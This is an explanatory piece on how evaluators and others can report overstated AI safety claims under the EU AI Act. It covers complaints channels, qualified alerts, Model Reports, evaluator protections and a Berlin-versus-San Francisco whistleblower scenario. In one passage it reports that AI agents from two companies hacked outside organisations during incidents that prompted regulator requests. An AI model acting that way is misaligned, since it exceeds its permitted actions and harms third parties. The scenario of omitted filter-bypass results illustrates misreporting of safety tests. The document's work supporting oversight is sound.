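The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel for companies that build their products on someone else's model to complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. An insurer that built a claims assistant on a developer's model could use this channel to complain about the developer's risk assessment. The insurer would have to give its name and enough information for the Commission to assess the complaint, but would rarely see the developer's confidential tests. An academic who finds a flaw in public documents could ask a company that uses the model to complain.

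### The scientific panel's qualified alert

The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt the AI Office to act by sending it a "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel may do this if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer, set out the facts and give reasons.

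An alert allows the Commission to assess the matter by demanding documents, asking for access to the model (including its source code) and appointing independent experts to evaluate it. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict or recall a model. An outside team with that access could check a developer's claims without the developer's invitation.

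The panel can send an alert about an exaggerated claim only if it has reason to think that the exaggeration hid a real danger, or that the developer wrongly kept a model out of the systemic-risk category. Anyone can bring a published finding to the panel's attention. The whistleblower tool is the better channel for an evaluator with confidential evidence, because it is less clear that a letter to a panel member would count as a report to an EU body under the Directive.

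### Which rule does an overstated claim break?

Unlike California's SB 53, the AI Act has no general ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its most relevant provision, Article 55, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

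An exaggerated marketing claim doesn't by itself breach Article 55. A developer that advertises a filter as "impossible to bypass" has still assessed the risk if it has tested the filter thoroughly and knows its weaknesses. But a developer that cancelled the remaining tests because it believed the claim may have breached Article 55.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. According to the European Commission, the Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. A signatory that departs from the Code does not automatically break the law, because it can show in another way that it complies with the Act. But the departure is useful evidence for someone who has to explain why she suspects a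 breach.

Signatories promise to give the AI Office a "Model Report" for each new model, normally by the time they release it in the EU. In it, they must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and include all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires.

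A signatory has to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been "materially undermined". One example in the Code is a development suggesting that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. An outside review could provide such grounds, so a signatory that ignored a serious finding might be breaching the Code. But METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report despite the report's weak survey. If a Model Report had relied on the same survey, METR's criticism might not have required Anthropic to update it.

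The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. The Code does not explicitly require the summary to express as much uncertainty as the full report, but the AI Office has both texts and can compare them. If it had received a private estimate close to two and a public summary that read "not yet by a factor of 2", it could have spotted the difference without METR's help.

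| Where the overstated claim appears | Rule it might break | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| A reply to the Commission's formal request for information | Article 101, which allows fines for misleading replies | Strong, if the developer was at least negligent |
| The Model Report | Article 55, with the Code as a guide | Good, if the error affects the assessment of a systemic risk |
| The public summary | Article 55, with the Code as a guide | Weaker, especially if the full report is accurate |
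| An interview, advertisement or research paper | No specific rule for general-purpose models | Weak, unless the claim reveals a failure to assess the risk |

A misleading advertisement could also breach EU consumer law, which the Whistleblower Directive covers too. National consumer authorities usually deal with such cases.

The maximum fine for a general-purpose model provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million, far more than the maximum penalty under SB 53.

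### What the Code promises evaluators

The Code expects developers to have independent external evaluators assess models with systemic risk, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers must include any available reports from these evaluators in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

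The developer must also describe the access and resources that the evaluators had, or arrange for them to describe these directly to the AI Office. An evaluator who got only three days with a model could then tell the regulator so in her own words. This is a limited form of confidential escalation, since it covers the conditions of the work and not every finding.

After releasing a model, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are no riskier than one already assessed are exempt. Signatories promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

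Evaluators must also follow the developer's published disclosure procedure. That procedure must not let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer period is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

This limit is much better for evaluators than the clause OpenAI published in 2025, which sets no deadline. If OpenAI never answered an evaluator who had access under this part of the Code, and then sued her for publishing after 30 business days, it would probably break its promise. But the promise concerns tests of released models, so a reviewer who spends three months reading internal documents, or who studies a model the company never releases, cannot safely rely on it.

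The Code's other passage on retaliation is broader but weaker. Measure 8.3 lists possible signs of a "healthy risk culture", including that the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against people who share information about systemic risks with the authorities and have reasonable grounds to believe it. Unlike the Directive, this covers risks that break no law. But the signs are only examples, so a developer could fall short on one and still argue that its culture is healthy overall. The information must also come from work "performed for the Signatory", and someone could argue that METR works for the public instead.

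The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, cited Measure 8.3 when it examined their whistleblowing records. The institute knew of no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents at Anthropic since the summer 2025 edition of its assessment. The lack of reports is weak evidence of a healthy culture, because people who stay silent or settle privately leave no public record.

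### The same misstatement in Berlin and San Francisco

Suppose an American evaluation organisation employs Lena in Berlin and Grace in San Francisco. Both are reviewing a model that a Californian developer sells in Europe. The developer states in its Model Report that none of 400 test attacks got past its biological weapons filter. A confidential log shows that 12 did, and that staff left them out. Lena and Grace have both signed the developer's nondisclosure agreement, which is governed by Californian law. They report the omission to the developer, which refuses to correct the figure.

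Both could reasonably suspect a breach of Article 55, because the developer used a false result to justify releasing the model.

| | Lena, in Berlin | Grace, in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| May she use the AI Office's tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Can she send the log without breaching her agreement? | Yes, under the Directive, if the log is necessary to reveal the breach | Probably not with any certainty; the Directive is unlikely to protect her |
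| May she go to the press? | Yes, if she meets one of the conditions in Article 15 | Only with what is already public or what her contract allows |
| What else can she do? | Report to a German authority, which would have to pass the case on if it couldn't handle it | Report a suspected breach of SB 53 to California's Attorney General, with immunity under trade-secret law |

Lena has a good but uncertain claim to protection. Germany's whistleblower law, the *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023), protects people who, like Lena, learn of breaches in connection with their professional activities. But it covers only breaches that fall under the laws and subjects it lists. The list is so specific that lawmakers had to change a single cross-reference in December 2025 to account for a new cybersecurity law (Forum Verlag, *Änderungen durch das Gesetz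 zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie*, 2025).

It is unclear whether Germany has added the AI Act to the list. The list does include product safety, and AIWI argues that the AI Act came under the Directive before August 2026 because it is a product safety law. German courts must also interpret national law in line with EU law as far as the national law's wording allows. Lena would probably win, but she should check the current list with a lawyer before she sends the log.

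She should also choose the AI Office over a German regulator. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) makes the Federal Network Agency the central office for complaints under the AI Act, but that law covers AI systems. Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

The developer could still sue Lena in California. A German court would probably apply the German protection whatever law the nondisclosure agreement named, because the Directive does not allow contracts to waive it. A Californian court would decide for itself and could give more weight to the agreement's choice of Californian law. It is also unclear whether Lena could enforce a German order to restore her access to the developer's offices in San Francisco.

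Grace can use the tool because the AI Office accepts reports from outside the EU. AIWI writes that a California-based employee would not receive the EU's protection against retaliation, which it thinks depends on having a contract under EU law. American trade-secret immunity wouldn't cover a report to the AI Office either. If the developer has also misled its shareholders, the SEC's rules may protect Grace, but AIWI notes that this requires a separate procedure.

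Anonymity would be her main defence, but she could also reduce the risk by not attaching the log. If she told the AI Office only that it should ask for the filter's complete test results, it could demand them from the developer under Article 91. Even this might breach her agreement, but it would reveal much less than the log. The developer would risk a fine if it sent a misleading answer.

Lena could also make the report for both of them, as long as she had learned of the misstatement through her own work. An evaluation organisation that expects trouble could therefore put someone in the EU on each review team. Grace would still take a risk by passing Lena evidence that Lena was not supposed to see.

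If the developer used the model only internally, in California, neither woman could be confident that she was reporting a breach, because the Act's duties mainly concern models on the EU market.

### Use of the channels so far

The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the whistleblower tool has received, or whether any led to an investigation. Member states must send the Commission annual statistics on reports to their own authorities, but this duty doesn't cover reports to the AI Office. The scientific panel does not appear to have announced a qualified alert either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

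The AI Office has begun to use its other powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report on requests about two incidents that summer, in which the companies' AI agents hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, listed "external evaluation" among the subjects of the requests. No public information suggests that a whistleblower prompted the requests. Legal experts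 disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents.

Critics mostly doubt that the AI Office has enough people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. AIWI welcomed the whistleblower tool but listed the AI Office's unproven ability to enforce the Act among the tool's limitations. Unlike the SEC, the AI Office also pays no rewards for useful tips.

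A shortage of staff would particularly affect confidential reports. Three people can acknowledge a report within a week, but someone with technical training then has to decide whether excluding 12 test results was a reasonable judgement or a breach. If the AI Office can't decide within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the evaluator in the EU may be entitled to publish, while her colleague in California will still have to keep quiet.
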